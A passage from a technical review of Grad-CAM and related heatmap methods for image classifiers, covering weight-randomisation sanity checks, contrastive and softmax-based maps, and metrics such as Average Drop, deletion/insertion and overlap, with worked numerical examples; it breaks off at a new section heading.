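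*Hidden Monotonicity* reports a test of deconvolution, the method on which guided backpropagation builds. Randomising only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 left a rank correlation of 0.999 between the old and new maps. Such a map therefore shows practically nothing about how the network turns its features into classes. SSIM fell to 0.481, so it would have hidden this insensitivity.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by the guided backpropagation map, so it is zero wherever either of them is zero. Suppose a row of five pixels has edges at the second and fourth, and randomising the weights exactly reverses the heatmap.

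| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, both networks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heatmap, trained network | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Heatmap, random network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product, trained network | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Product, random network | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The two heatmaps have a rank correlation of −1, the lowest possible, but the two products have a rank correlation of 0.875. The Grad-CAM factor has changed completely, yet the product shows the same lines, only with different brightness.

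*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) examines integrated gradients, which usually multiplies the averaged gradients by the pixel values. This multiplication makes the image show through even when the gradients are noise. Without it, the maps for an Inception network soon looked random as the weights were randomised, and their SSIM was only about half as high. Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the pixel values, so its failure has a different cause.

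### What passing the test proves

Passing the randomisation test shows that a method's maps depend on the weights, but it does not show that they highlight the right region. If every Grad-CAM heatmap were flipped from left to right, the maps would pass exactly as well as the originals, because flipping both maps in a pair leaves their rank correlation unchanged. Yet the flipped maps would place a dog on the wrong side of the photograph. Similarly, Grad-CAM could pass on the masked VGG-16 while highlighting an animal that cannot affect the network's output.

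Dependence on the weights isn't always a virtue either, since further training can change a network's heatmaps while leaving its accuracy almost intact.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" is open to dispute.

### The objection that the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network might well produce a map that highlights the digit, which is also what a correct map for the trained network would highlight. The two maps would then agree even if the method had no fault. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, could have the same effect. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test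 it on.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what is visible:

- In half of the MNIST images, they deleted the lower half of the digit, and the network had to tell whole digits from cut ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- They joined two small ImageNet photographs, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

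Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For the joined photographs, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from one not trained on this task covered both pictures.

This refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. But someone with an ordinary photograph of one object still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also tested only plain gradients and guided backpropagation, and their evidence consists of example pictures rather than similarity scores. Grad-CAM still passes the test, but its pass is less impressive if guided backpropagation can pass too, because the test then does little to separate good methods from bad ones.

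The effect of randomising weights also depends on the kind of data. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised a language model that classified film reviews, the attributions from integrated gradients changed immediately, even in the version that multiplies by the input.

### Recent uses

Papers that use heatmaps now routinely include the parameter test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran it with Quantus, a software toolkit that can randomise layers from the top down, from the bottom up or one at a time. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) applied it to a new heatmap method on VGG-16. In its example of a sea lion, the animal's overall shape fades from the map before the fine edges do.

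Two papers from 2026 report an unusually clear result for Grad-CAM. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* and *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), which covers crop disease classification, both randomised the classifier head and the last stage of convolutions. The heatmaps had concentrated on the hand or the leaf, but became nearly uniform after randomisation. Both papers conclude that the trained maps reflect learned weights and not the edges in the image. This conclusion is fair, because an edge detector would still have drawn outlines.

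The two results are not fully independent, because the papers share two authors and most of the network design. The networks' heads have hidden fully connected layers, but these receive only the mean and maximum of each channel, so unlike VGG-16's they have no separate weights for each position. Neither paper gives a similarity score for this test. Both describe rescaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, which would stretch even slight differences over the whole colour range. If this test used the same rescaling, a map that still looks uniform may be blank because the weighted sum was negative everywhere.

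*FedXCrop* (2026), another study of crop diseases, does report scores, and they show a more gradual change. Over 40 images of apple leaves, the rank correlation between the Grad-CAM maps before and after randomisation was 0.39 with a random classifier and 0.37 when the last block of features was also random. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.18 only after the middle and early blocks were random too. Some similarity is to be expected when only the classifier is random, because this changes the channel weights but not the feature maps.

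## Heatmaps for two classes in the same image

A softmax classifier predicts "cat" when the cat score is higher than every other class score, but Grad-CAM computes its map for "cat" from the cat score alone. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) lists Grad-CAM among the methods that answer "Why P?", where P is the predicted class. A good map for "cat" may therefore not explain why the network predicted "cat" rather than "dog".

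### The dog in the airliner image

An adversarial image is an image altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" ended at 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Selvaraju and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as robust to adversarial noise because its "boxer" map still covered the dog and its "tiger cat" map still covered the cat.

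The maps locate the animals reliably, but the boxer map doesn't show that the network gave "boxer" a probability near zero. Grad-CAM divides each map by its own largest value, so a map that peaks at 0.01 looks as strong as one that peaks at 100. The finished map shows where the support for a class lies, but not how much support there was or whether another class had more.

The boxer map may still be faithful to the boxer score. From the two probabilities, the airliner score is about 46 higher than the boxer score, since ln(0.9999 / (1.1 × 10⁻²⁰)) ≈ 46. The noise could have produced that difference by raising the airliner score without changing the boxer score, in which case the boxer map should not have changed. Selvaraju and colleagues show maps only for the dog and the cat, so readers can't see which parts of the image supported "airliner".

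### Same probabilities, different maps

Leaving out the rescaling would not solve the problem. As the single-layer example showed, raising a weight equally for every class can change a map without changing any probability. Take a network with two channels and two positions. It adds up each feature map (sum pooling, which is average pooling without the division by $Z$) and passes the sums to a linear layer:

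$$A^1 = [2, 0], \quad A^2 = [0, 1], \quad w^{\text{cat}} = (1, 0), \quad w^{\text{dog}} = (0, 1).$$

The scores are 2 for cat and 1 for dog, which softmax turns into 73% and 27%. The cat map is [2, 0], so all the support for "cat" comes from the first position.

Adding (0, 3) to the weights of both classes changes the scores to 5 and 4 but leaves the probabilities the same. The cat map becomes [2, 3], which is brightest at the second position, where the evidence for "dog" is. A map of the difference between the two scores is [2, −1] in both networks. Its values add up to 1, the gap between the scores.

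Such a change can also hide evidence. Subtracting 2 from the first channel's weight for both classes again leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the cat map becomes [−2, 0], which is blank after the ReLU. The "additive logit shift" and "sign collapse" that *Beyond Softmax* describes as two separate distortions are the same operation with opposite signs.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, gave the general version. Adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the scores' gradients but none of the probabilities, so they call the scores of single classes "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, took a trained VGG-19, which has fully connected layers like VGG-16's, and added ten times the sum of the activations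 in the top left cell to every class score. In their examples, Grad-CAM then highlighted the top left corner whatever the class, although the network's probabilities stayed the same.

Ordinary training makes such a large common term unlikely. In plain gradient descent, the update to a last-layer weight is proportional to the class's probability minus its target (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest). These differences sum to zero across the classes, so the updates don't change a hidden unit's average weight across classes. That average starts near zero, and weight decay shrinks it further.

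Centring the example's weights in this way gives (0.5, −0.5) for cat and (−0.5, 0.5) for dog. The cat map is then [1, −0.5], half the difference map. With 1,000 classes, however, centring only contrasts "cat" with the average class, and most classes are nothing like cats or dogs, so features that cats and dogs share, such as fur, stay in both maps.

### How much the maps overlap

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how similar the maps for two classes are. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. For each image they made one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the runner-up, and recorded the share of the brightest 5% of pixels that the two maps had in common. They then tested whether the median overlap was below 50%, a lenient threshold since two random selections would overlap by about 5%.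 The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. A small p-value is evidence that the median overlap was below 50%.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
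| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

A p-value of 1 in this one-sided test means that the overlaps were mostly above half, which is a stronger result than a lack of evidence. So Grad-CAM usually gave similar maps for the two leading classes on ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

The two leading classes are often close relatives, such as two breeds of dog, and the same pixels may well raise both scores. Williamson and colleagues treat the overlap between the two classes' heatmaps as a failure of the method. But on a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at the last layer gives CAM's map, which divides the class score exactly among positions, so a large overlap there correctly describes two similar scores. It is misleading only when someone reads the map as the reason for choosing one breed over the other.

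Passing the test does not show that a method is good, either. On VGG-19, Grad-CAM++ passed and Grad-CAM failed. Yet hiding the 5% of pixels that were brightest in the heatmap lowered the network's confidence by an average of only 0.102 with Grad-CAM++, compared with 0.133 with Grad-CAM.

The good results on DenseNet-201 depend on the layer used. Williamson and colleagues used the last convolution, where they found fewer than 20 active channels per class, and they attribute the result to a compact set of class-specific features. But in a standard DenseNet-201 this convolution outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels the classifier receives, so the maps leave out nearly all of the classifier's input. At the final normalisation layer, which contains all the channels, Grad-CAM's p-value was 1 again.

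*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports a different kind of insensitivity, across images. Two networks classified wafer defects equally well. For most defect types, each network's Grad-CAM maps had a bright patch in roughly the same quadrant, but the quadrant differed between the networks. A term common to all class scores could cause this. Subtracting one class's map from another's for the same image would test this explanation by removing any such term.

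### Contrastive maps

The most direct fix is to backpropagate from the difference $y^c - y^d$ instead of $y^c$. This leaves the trained network unchanged and works with any head, including VGG-16's, although averaging the gradients still causes the same errors. The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. A position with the value −1 for cat and −5 for dog favours cat by 4, but the ReLU sets both values to 0, so subtracting afterwards gives 0.

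*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses $y^c - \gamma y^d$, usually with $\gamma = 0.6$, and averages over the three most similar classes. One example is a blue grosbeak, a bird with a blue body like that of another species, the grandala. The ordinary maps for the two species both cover the body and are nearly identical, while the contrastive map highlights the wings, where the species differ.

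One test of the method hid the brightest 5% of pixels in the heatmap and measured how much more the target class's probability fell than the similar class's. On photographs of 525 bird species, this difference rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with the new method. The gain is modest, and the measure rewards the same contrast that the method builds in. Scores barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076 (lower is better), on a standard test that removes pixels in order of brightness and tracks only the target class.

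Backpropagating from the softmax probability also contrasts the classes, because its gradient subtracts the other classes' score gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proves that, before the ReLU, the resulting map is a sum of differences between the target's raw-score map and each other class's, with each difference multiplied by both classes' probabilities. If the target is cat and dog is the only other class with substantial probability, the result is roughly proportional to the cat map minus the dog map. In a ResNet-18 example, the raw-score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog, but the probability map did not.

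The drawback is that the probability's gradient becomes tiny when the network is nearly certain. In another photograph, ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability map missed the animal. Rescaling could fix a faint map but not this one, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the axolotl's term disappears from the gradient. The paper's remedy, ReST, backpropagates from $y^c + \ln p^c$. This keeps the map from vanishing but brings back the raw score and its arbitrary common term. The logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p^c}{1-p^c}$, would avoid both problems if the software computed it from the raw scores. Its map is the target's raw-score map minus a weighted average of the other classes' maps, with weights that add up to 1 however certain the network is.

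CASE removes from the target's gradients whatever they share with a set of rival classes. From labelled validation images, it finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, and averages their gradients. If $g^c$ is the list of all the gradients for the target and $\bar g$ is this average, CASE keeps

$$g^c_\perp = g^c - \frac{\langle g^c, \bar g\rangle}{\lVert \bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g,$$

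the part of $g^c$ at right angles to $\bar g$. The network again stays as it is, at the cost of three more backward passes.

This table applies the remedies to the example with two positions, with dog as the only rival. The values are from before the ReLU.

| Map for "cat" | Original weights | After adding (0, 3) | After subtracting (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | [2, 0] | [2, 3] | [−2, 0] |
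| Cat score minus dog score | [2, −1] | [2, −1] | [2, −1] |
| Softmax probability | [0.39, −0.20] | [0.39, −0.20] | [0.39, −0.20] |
| Finer-CAM, γ = 0.6 | [2, −0.6] | [2, 0.6] | [0.4, −0.6] |
| ReST | [2.54, −0.27] | [2.54, 2.73] | [−1.46, −0.27] |
| CASE | [2, 0] | [2, 0] | [−0.4, −0.4] |

All three networks make identical predictions, but only the full difference and the probability give the same map for all three. The CASE map stays the same after the first change but is blank after the second.

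CASE does well in the overlap test partly because of its design, since the runner-up will often be among the classes whose shared gradients it removes. Hiding its brightest pixels lowered the network's confidence about as much as hiding Grad-CAM's, with no significant difference on any of the four networks. On VGG-19, hiding the brightest pixels from LayerCAM or Score-CAM lowered confidence significantly more. Williamson and colleagues reasonably reply that the pixels that separate two classes need not be the ones whose removal lowers confidence most.

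### A second head with sigmoid outputs

The extra sigmoid branch in *Beyond Softmax* is meant to remove the common term. It has the same design as the classifier's head but new weights, and it is trained to predict separately for each class whether the image belongs to it. A sigmoid converts each score to a probability independently, so raising every score by the same amount now changes the outputs. The convolutional layers and the original head stay frozen, so the classifier's predictions don't change.

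The new head reduced the Average Drop of Grad-CAM on VGG-16 from 56.10% to 9.96% for 196 car models, but only from 38.88% to 35.66% for 200 bird species. CAM's Average Drop on the cars worsened from 31.45% to 43.58%, which the paper omits from its list of exceptions.

The method also sets negative channel weights to zero, which matters a great deal. The table shows the share of ImageNet images that were given both the right class and a good enough bounding box.

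| Network and method | Original head | New head, all weights | New head, positive weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 43.13% | 40.12% | 43.14% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 37.04% | 43.24% | 44.68% |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 47.69% | 39.82% | 49.44% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 41.14% | 41.11% | 40.34% |

For CAM, the new head alone made the boxes worse, and dropping the negative weights offset this. The paper doesn't test the original head without its negative weights, so the gain on ResNet-50 may have little to do with softmax. Discarding the signs is also odd, since the paper criticises softmax for losing them. The new head helped most clearly with Grad-CAM on VGG-16, where it added 6.2 points on its own.

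Even that result depends on how the new head is trained. Each ImageNet image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for the other 999, so training weights positives 999 times as heavily as negatives. With equal weights, the figure for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 fell from 44.68% to 9.28%. The classifier and its predictions were the same in both cases, so the difference can't come from how it made them.

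The paper gives a 5% increase in the number of weights for VGG-16, but this is for a version with only 20 million weights. Copying the three fully connected layers of an unmodified VGG-16 would nearly double the number of weights.

### When the raw score is the better choice

A contrastive map can highlight regions that added nothing to the score of the class it is meant to explain. Suppose the example image has a third position, where a third channel has an activation of 1 and weights of 0 for cat and −3 for dog. The difference map is then [2, −1, 3]. The third position is the brightest, although it added nothing to the cat score and only lowered the dog score. The raw-score map for cat, [2, 0, 0], is the better choice for finding what in the photograph resembled a cat.

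The choice between probability and raw score matters most when several classes are present. With the adversarial photograph, a probability map for "boxer" would essentially be the boxer map minus the airliner map, which helps explain why "boxer" lost. The raw-score map can show the evidence for a dog regardless of what else the network detected. However, people don't always recognise which class such a map is for. In the crowd test by Selvaraju and colleagues, workers named the right one of two classes for 61.23% of Guided Grad-CAM pictures, compared with 44.44% for guided backpropagation. That is a clear improvement, but not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

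Researchers disagree about whether to use raw scores or probabilities by default. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, because training compares those with the correct labels, but they accept that Grad-CAM may do better with raw scores because the gradients of probabilities can vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities. Tests that rate a map by the change in class probability can't settle the question fairly because, as *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) points out, they give an obvious advantage to methods that backpropagate from that same probability.

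## Scoring heatmaps by hidden pixels and by object outlines

Researchers mostly compare heatmap methods with two kinds of score. One measures how much the class probability changes when part of the image is hidden. The other measures how well the heatmap's bright region matches a hand-drawn outline of the object. The two kinds can rank the same pair of heatmaps in opposite orders.

### Five scores for one image

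Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced Average Drop together with Grad-CAM++, because a good match with hand-drawn boxes need not reflect what drove the network's decision. If $Y_i$ is the network's confidence in the class for the whole image $i$ and $O_i$ its confidence for the masked image (the image multiplied by its heatmap), then over $N$ images

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}.$$

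A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50%, and a rise counts as zero. Increase in Confidence, which some papers call Average Increase, is the share of images for which $O_i$ is higher than $Y_i$.

Deletion and insertion curves come from the 2018 paper on RISE, the method that hides random parts of the image. *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot, 2022) describes both curves. Deletion removes pixels from the brightest in the heatmap to the dimmest and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. Insertion starts from a strongly blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score is the area under the curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

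The usual overlap score is intersection over union (IoU). A threshold turns the heatmap into a shape, and IoU is the area shared by this shape and the object's outline, divided by the total area the two cover.

Suppose an image has four equal patches, showing a dog's head, the dog's body, some grass and a cat. The network's probability for "dog" is

$$p = 0.1 + 0.6\,h + 0.2\,b + 0.1\,g - 0.1\,c,$$

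where each letter is 1 if its patch is fully visible and 0 if it is black. The whole image gets 0.9. A map of the exact contributions, after the ReLU and division by the maximum, is 1 for the head, 0.33 for the body, 0.17 for the grass and 0 for the cat. A broader map might have 0.9, 1, 0.8 and 0.

Masking the image with the exact map lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.78, a drop of 13%. Deleting the patches from brightest to dimmest on this map gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the area under the line joining them is 0.225. For the overlap, a patch is bright if its value is above half of the maximum.

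| Score | Exact map | Broad map | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 13% | 0% | Broad |
| Did confidence rise? | No | Yes, to 0.92 | Broad |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.325 | Exact |
| Insertion from black (higher is better) | 0.775 | 0.675 | Exact |
| Overlap with the dog's outline | 0.50 | 0.67 | Broad |

Average Drop penalises the exact map for showing patches in proportion to their contributions. The dog's body added 0.2 to the probability, a third as much as the head, so the map shows it at a third of full brightness. Multiplying the image by the map then removes two thirds of the body's contribution. A map would score best by putting a 1 on every patch that helped, however little.

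When the probability is a plain sum, as in this example, ranking pixels by the exact map gives the best possible deletion and insertion scores. Real networks are not plain sums, so a faithful map can score worse than a less faithful one on these measures too.

Deletion and insertion have the opposite weakness, since they use only the order of the pixels. A map with values 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0 would get the same areas as the exact map, although it makes the grass look as important as the head. Zhukov and colleagues describe a proposed remedy that correlates the brightness of the pixels removed at each step with the change in the class score. In the example, the correlation is 0.99 for the exact map and 0.69 for the broad one.

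### Overlap and what the network used

Draelos and Carin computed overlaps for the networks in which HiResCAM provably shows the exact contributions. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, Grad-CAM's average overlap was 31.8% and HiResCAM's was 29.1% with the ResNet-34 variant. With the DenseNet-121 variant, the averages were 29.4% and 28.9%. Draelos and Carin chose the best threshold separately for each method, class and network, so a poor choice of threshold doesn't explain Grad-CAM's higher averages.

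Grad-CAM had a real lead over HiResCAM with the ResNet-34 variant, overlapping better with the object outlines in 13 of the 20 classes and tying in two. For sofas, Grad-CAM's overlap was 36.3% and HiResCAM's was 28.3%. The two methods were nearly even with the DenseNet-121 variant. Grad-CAM was ahead in 11 classes, but HiResCAM did clearly better on birds (31.4% against 25.4%) and airplanes (35.5% against 30.6%).

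Overlap is a poor test of faithfulness because it can favour the less faithful heatmap, and Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should use it as one. Comparing a heatmap with an object's outline assumes that the network used the object itself to recognise it. If the network recognised a train from the tracks, or a horse from the watermark, researchers would reject a faithful heatmap for revealing the fault they hoped to find. Draelos and Carin also object to asking people how well a heatmap fits the object, because that amounts to estimating the overlap by eye. Comparing heatmaps with records of where people look, as Zhukov and colleagues do, makes a similar assumption.

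This argument seems right for ordinary photographs, but it doesn't apply to tests in which the experimenter controls what can affect the score, such as the one Rao and colleagues ran with four photographs and separate heads. In that test, brightness outside the connected photograph is an error whatever the network learned.

Overlap with object outlines is the proper score when the aim is to find objects. In weakly supervised segmentation, a program learns to outline objects from images that have only class labels, which take much less work to produce than outlines. Methods for this task deliberately spread the heatmap over more of the object, which Grad-CAM's averaging often does already. Draelos and Carin accept that Grad-CAM may be the better starting point for such a program, since people who use the outlines have no reason to care whether the classifier used the whole object.

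They also propose using the overlap of a faithful map to judge the network rather than the map. They take HiResCAM's low overlaps as a sign that their networks relied partly on the background, but low overlap can also have other causes. The exact map of the dog has an overlap of only 0.50 because the network relied mainly on the head, yet the map's bright region contains no background. Coarse cells lower the overlap further. The share of brightness that falls outside the outline would measure background use more directly.

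### Grad-CAM against Grad-CAM++ in 2026

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* compares the two methods on 200 test images, with a random pixel ordering as a control.

| Score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 53.71% | 97.40% | – |
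| Confidence rose | 7.50% | 0.50% | – |

Grad-CAM does best on every score. Mandal and colleagues, who used a nearly identical network for plant diseases, report an Average Drop of 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. Both results contradict the 2018 claim that Grad-CAM++ keeps more of the network's confidence. *Fusion-CAM* reports some results that support the claim and others that contradict it. All values in the table are Average Drop.

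| Test | Head | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues, VGG-16, ImageNet | Three fully connected layers, no pooling to a mean | 46.56% | 36.84% |
| *Fusion-CAM*, VGG-16, ImageNet | The same | 16.88% | 21.10% |
| *Fusion-CAM*, VGG-16, VOC 2007 | The same | 30.92% | 26.96% |
| *Fusion-CAM*, ResNet-50, ImageNet | Channel means, one linear layer | 26.32% | 23.60% |
| Sign language | Channel means and maxima, three fully connected layers | 53.71% | 97.40% |
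| Plant disease | The same | 41.5% | 61.6% |

The sign-language paper attributes its result to map size. Its Grad-CAM++ maps are compact and stay on the fingers, while its Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and a little beyond. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the reverse on VGG-16, where Grad-CAM++ covered more of the object. In both studies, the method with the larger maps had the lower Average Drop. Size can't fully explain the sign-language result, though, because Grad-CAM also did better on deletion and insertion, which don't depend on how bright the map is.

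These results apply to VGG-16 only to a limited extent because the two 2026 networks have different heads. Their heads pool each channel first, so a channel's gradients are all equal except at the position of its maximum. Averaging them in Grad-CAM therefore loses much less information than it can in VGG-16.

The two networks also use Swish activations instead of ReLUs, and these can be slightly negative. With negative activations, Grad-CAM++'s position weights are no longer guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1/2, so a few channels could dominate the map. That might explain why the Grad-CAM++ maps were so compact, but neither paper examines the weights.

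In Mandal and colleagues' deletion test, the two methods scored 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 for a random order. They explain that the leaf fills most of the frame, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of diseased tissue visible. This is plausible, but the random order may also contribute to the result. If it scatters single pixels, removing them damages the texture of the whole leaf from the first step. A solid patch in a random place would be a fairer comparison. On insertion, both methods beat the random order, scoring 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902.

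### Dark images, large maps and the choice of fill

A masked photograph is unlike the network's training images, so the network's confidence may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the mask hides the evidence. Mandal and colleagues measured this effect, though for another purpose, when they darkened their test photographs evenly without hiding anything. Accuracy fell from 99.57% to 23.21% at the strongest of five levels. The strongest noise reduced it to 20.16%, and the strongest blur to 64.06%.

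Multiplying an image by a heatmap also darkens it, and a compact map darkens more of it than a broad one. Some of the 20-point gap in Average Drop between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on these photographs may therefore come from darkness alone. The sign-language result looks suspicious for a similar reason. The network starts out nearly certain in most cases, so an Average Drop of 97.40% leaves a confidence of about 2.6%, the same as guessing among 38 signs. The masked images probably contain almost no information the network can use, so the score can't show whether the map highlighted the right fingers.

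*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) takes the advantage of large maps to an extreme with a map called Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except for a single zero in the top left corner. The masked image is almost identical to the original, so Average Drop is close to zero and Increase in Confidence is usually very high. Although Fake-CAM explains nothing, it would beat every method in the tables above on Average Drop.

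*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), which tests a VGG-16 on photographs of celebrities' faces, tries to avoid this bias by hiding the bright region instead of keeping it. A high Average Drop is then good, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which version each one used. But reversing the mask does not remove the bias. In the dog example, the reversed drop is 76% for the exact map and 91% for the broad one, and a map of 1 everywhere would blacken the whole image. It is better to keep or hide the same share of pixels for every method, as deletion and insertion do at each step and as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did in their supplementary check.

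Every such test also needs a fill to replace the hidden pixels. No fill is uninformative for every photograph, although the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls the source of the fill an "uninformative reference" image. If a black dog is standing in a snowy field, filling its pixels with black changes very little, and the filled area still has the outline of a dog. A blurred fill avoids hard edges but keeps the colours, which may be enough to recognise a yellowing leaf.

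*Shap-CAM* (2022) sets pixels to zero or one, while the 2026 sign-language and plant-disease studies use a blurred copy of the image. Their deletion scores are therefore not comparable, and the networks also differ. Both 2026 studies report results for only one fill, so it is unclear whether their rankings of the methods would change with another.

The fill can change by accident. Software usually subtracts the average colour of the training images before it passes a photograph to the network. If it multiplies the photograph by the heatmap before this step, hidden pixels are black. If it multiplies afterwards, a zero stands for the average colour, a medium grey. This might partly explain why Grad-CAM's Average Drop for VGG-16 on ImageNet is 46.56% in one paper and 16.88% in another. The papers also used different samples of images, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues tracked the class that the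 network predicted, while *Fusion-CAM* tracks the correct one.

### Fusion-CAM and methods that optimise the test

Fusion-CAM combines a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map. It sets the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM values to zero, multiplies the image by each map in turn, and measures how far the class score rises above the score for a black image. These two increases serve as weights for adding the maps together. The method then weights the sum and the original Score-CAM map in the same way and merges them pixel by pixel. With $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the two weighted values at a pixel and $S = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|$ for their similarity, the result is

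$$L = S\,\max(L_1, L_2) + (1 - S)\,\frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}.$$

*Fusion-CAM* presents this rule as reinforcing the places where the maps agree. A little algebra suggests a more modest effect. The maximum of two numbers is their mean plus half their difference $d = |L_1 - L_2|$, so

$$L = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2} + \frac{d\,(1-d)}{2}.$$

Where the maps agree, $d$ is 0 and the rule returns their plain average. It adds the most, 0.125, where they differ by one half, and it never makes a pixel darker than the average. Since brighter maps score better on Average Drop, this step could improve the score without improving localization. In an experiment in *Fusion-CAM*, adding the components one at a time lowers Average Drop from 17.96% to 13.25%, but the experiment does not compare the merging rule with a plain average of the same two maps.

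The table gives the main results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with the areas under the curves on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average Drop | Confidence rose | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32% | 30.15% | 18.23 | 61.19 | 0.028 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13% | 32.85% | 21.13 | 64.90 | 4.036 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25% | 42.25% | 19.26 | 67.12 | 4.219 |

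Fusion-CAM has a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM (11.49% compared with 16.88% on VGG-16) and the best insertion score, but it does slightly worse than Grad-CAM on deletion. Average Drop favours methods that choose their weights by masking the image, as Fusion-CAM and Score-CAM do. The insertion result is better evidence because that score depends only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels.

On a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at the last layer already divides the class score exactly, so a method with half its Average Drop can't be dividing the score more accurately. It must instead be better at picking a region that preserves the prediction when the rest of the image is blacked out.

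Other recent methods are explicitly designed for that goal. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a greedy search that divides the image into 64 regions and repeatedly uncovers whichever one raises the class probability most. A full search takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the network. As expected, such methods lead on insertion, because each step of the search maximises the height of the insertion curve at that step.

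Greedy search can still miss regions that help only in combination, like the two inputs of the hidden unit $\max(0, a + b - 3)$, so Gu and colleagues first search for a good set of regions of a fixed size and then rank the rest. In one example, with a language model that answers questions about images, this raises the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

Such a search shows, almost by definition, which small part of an image is enough to produce the prediction over a given fill. The same score is less reliable evidence of how the network used the complete photograph, because the network made its original prediction with no regions missing.

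## The heatmaps in use: a biased classifier, chest scans and aerial photographs

To show that a heatmap helps people find faults in a network, someone has to notice something suspicious in the maps, change the data or the network, and then measure the result without relying on the maps again. A good deletion or overlap score doesn't show this. Many published studies report something suspicious in the maps but don't go on to make a change and measure its effect.

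### Doctors and nurses

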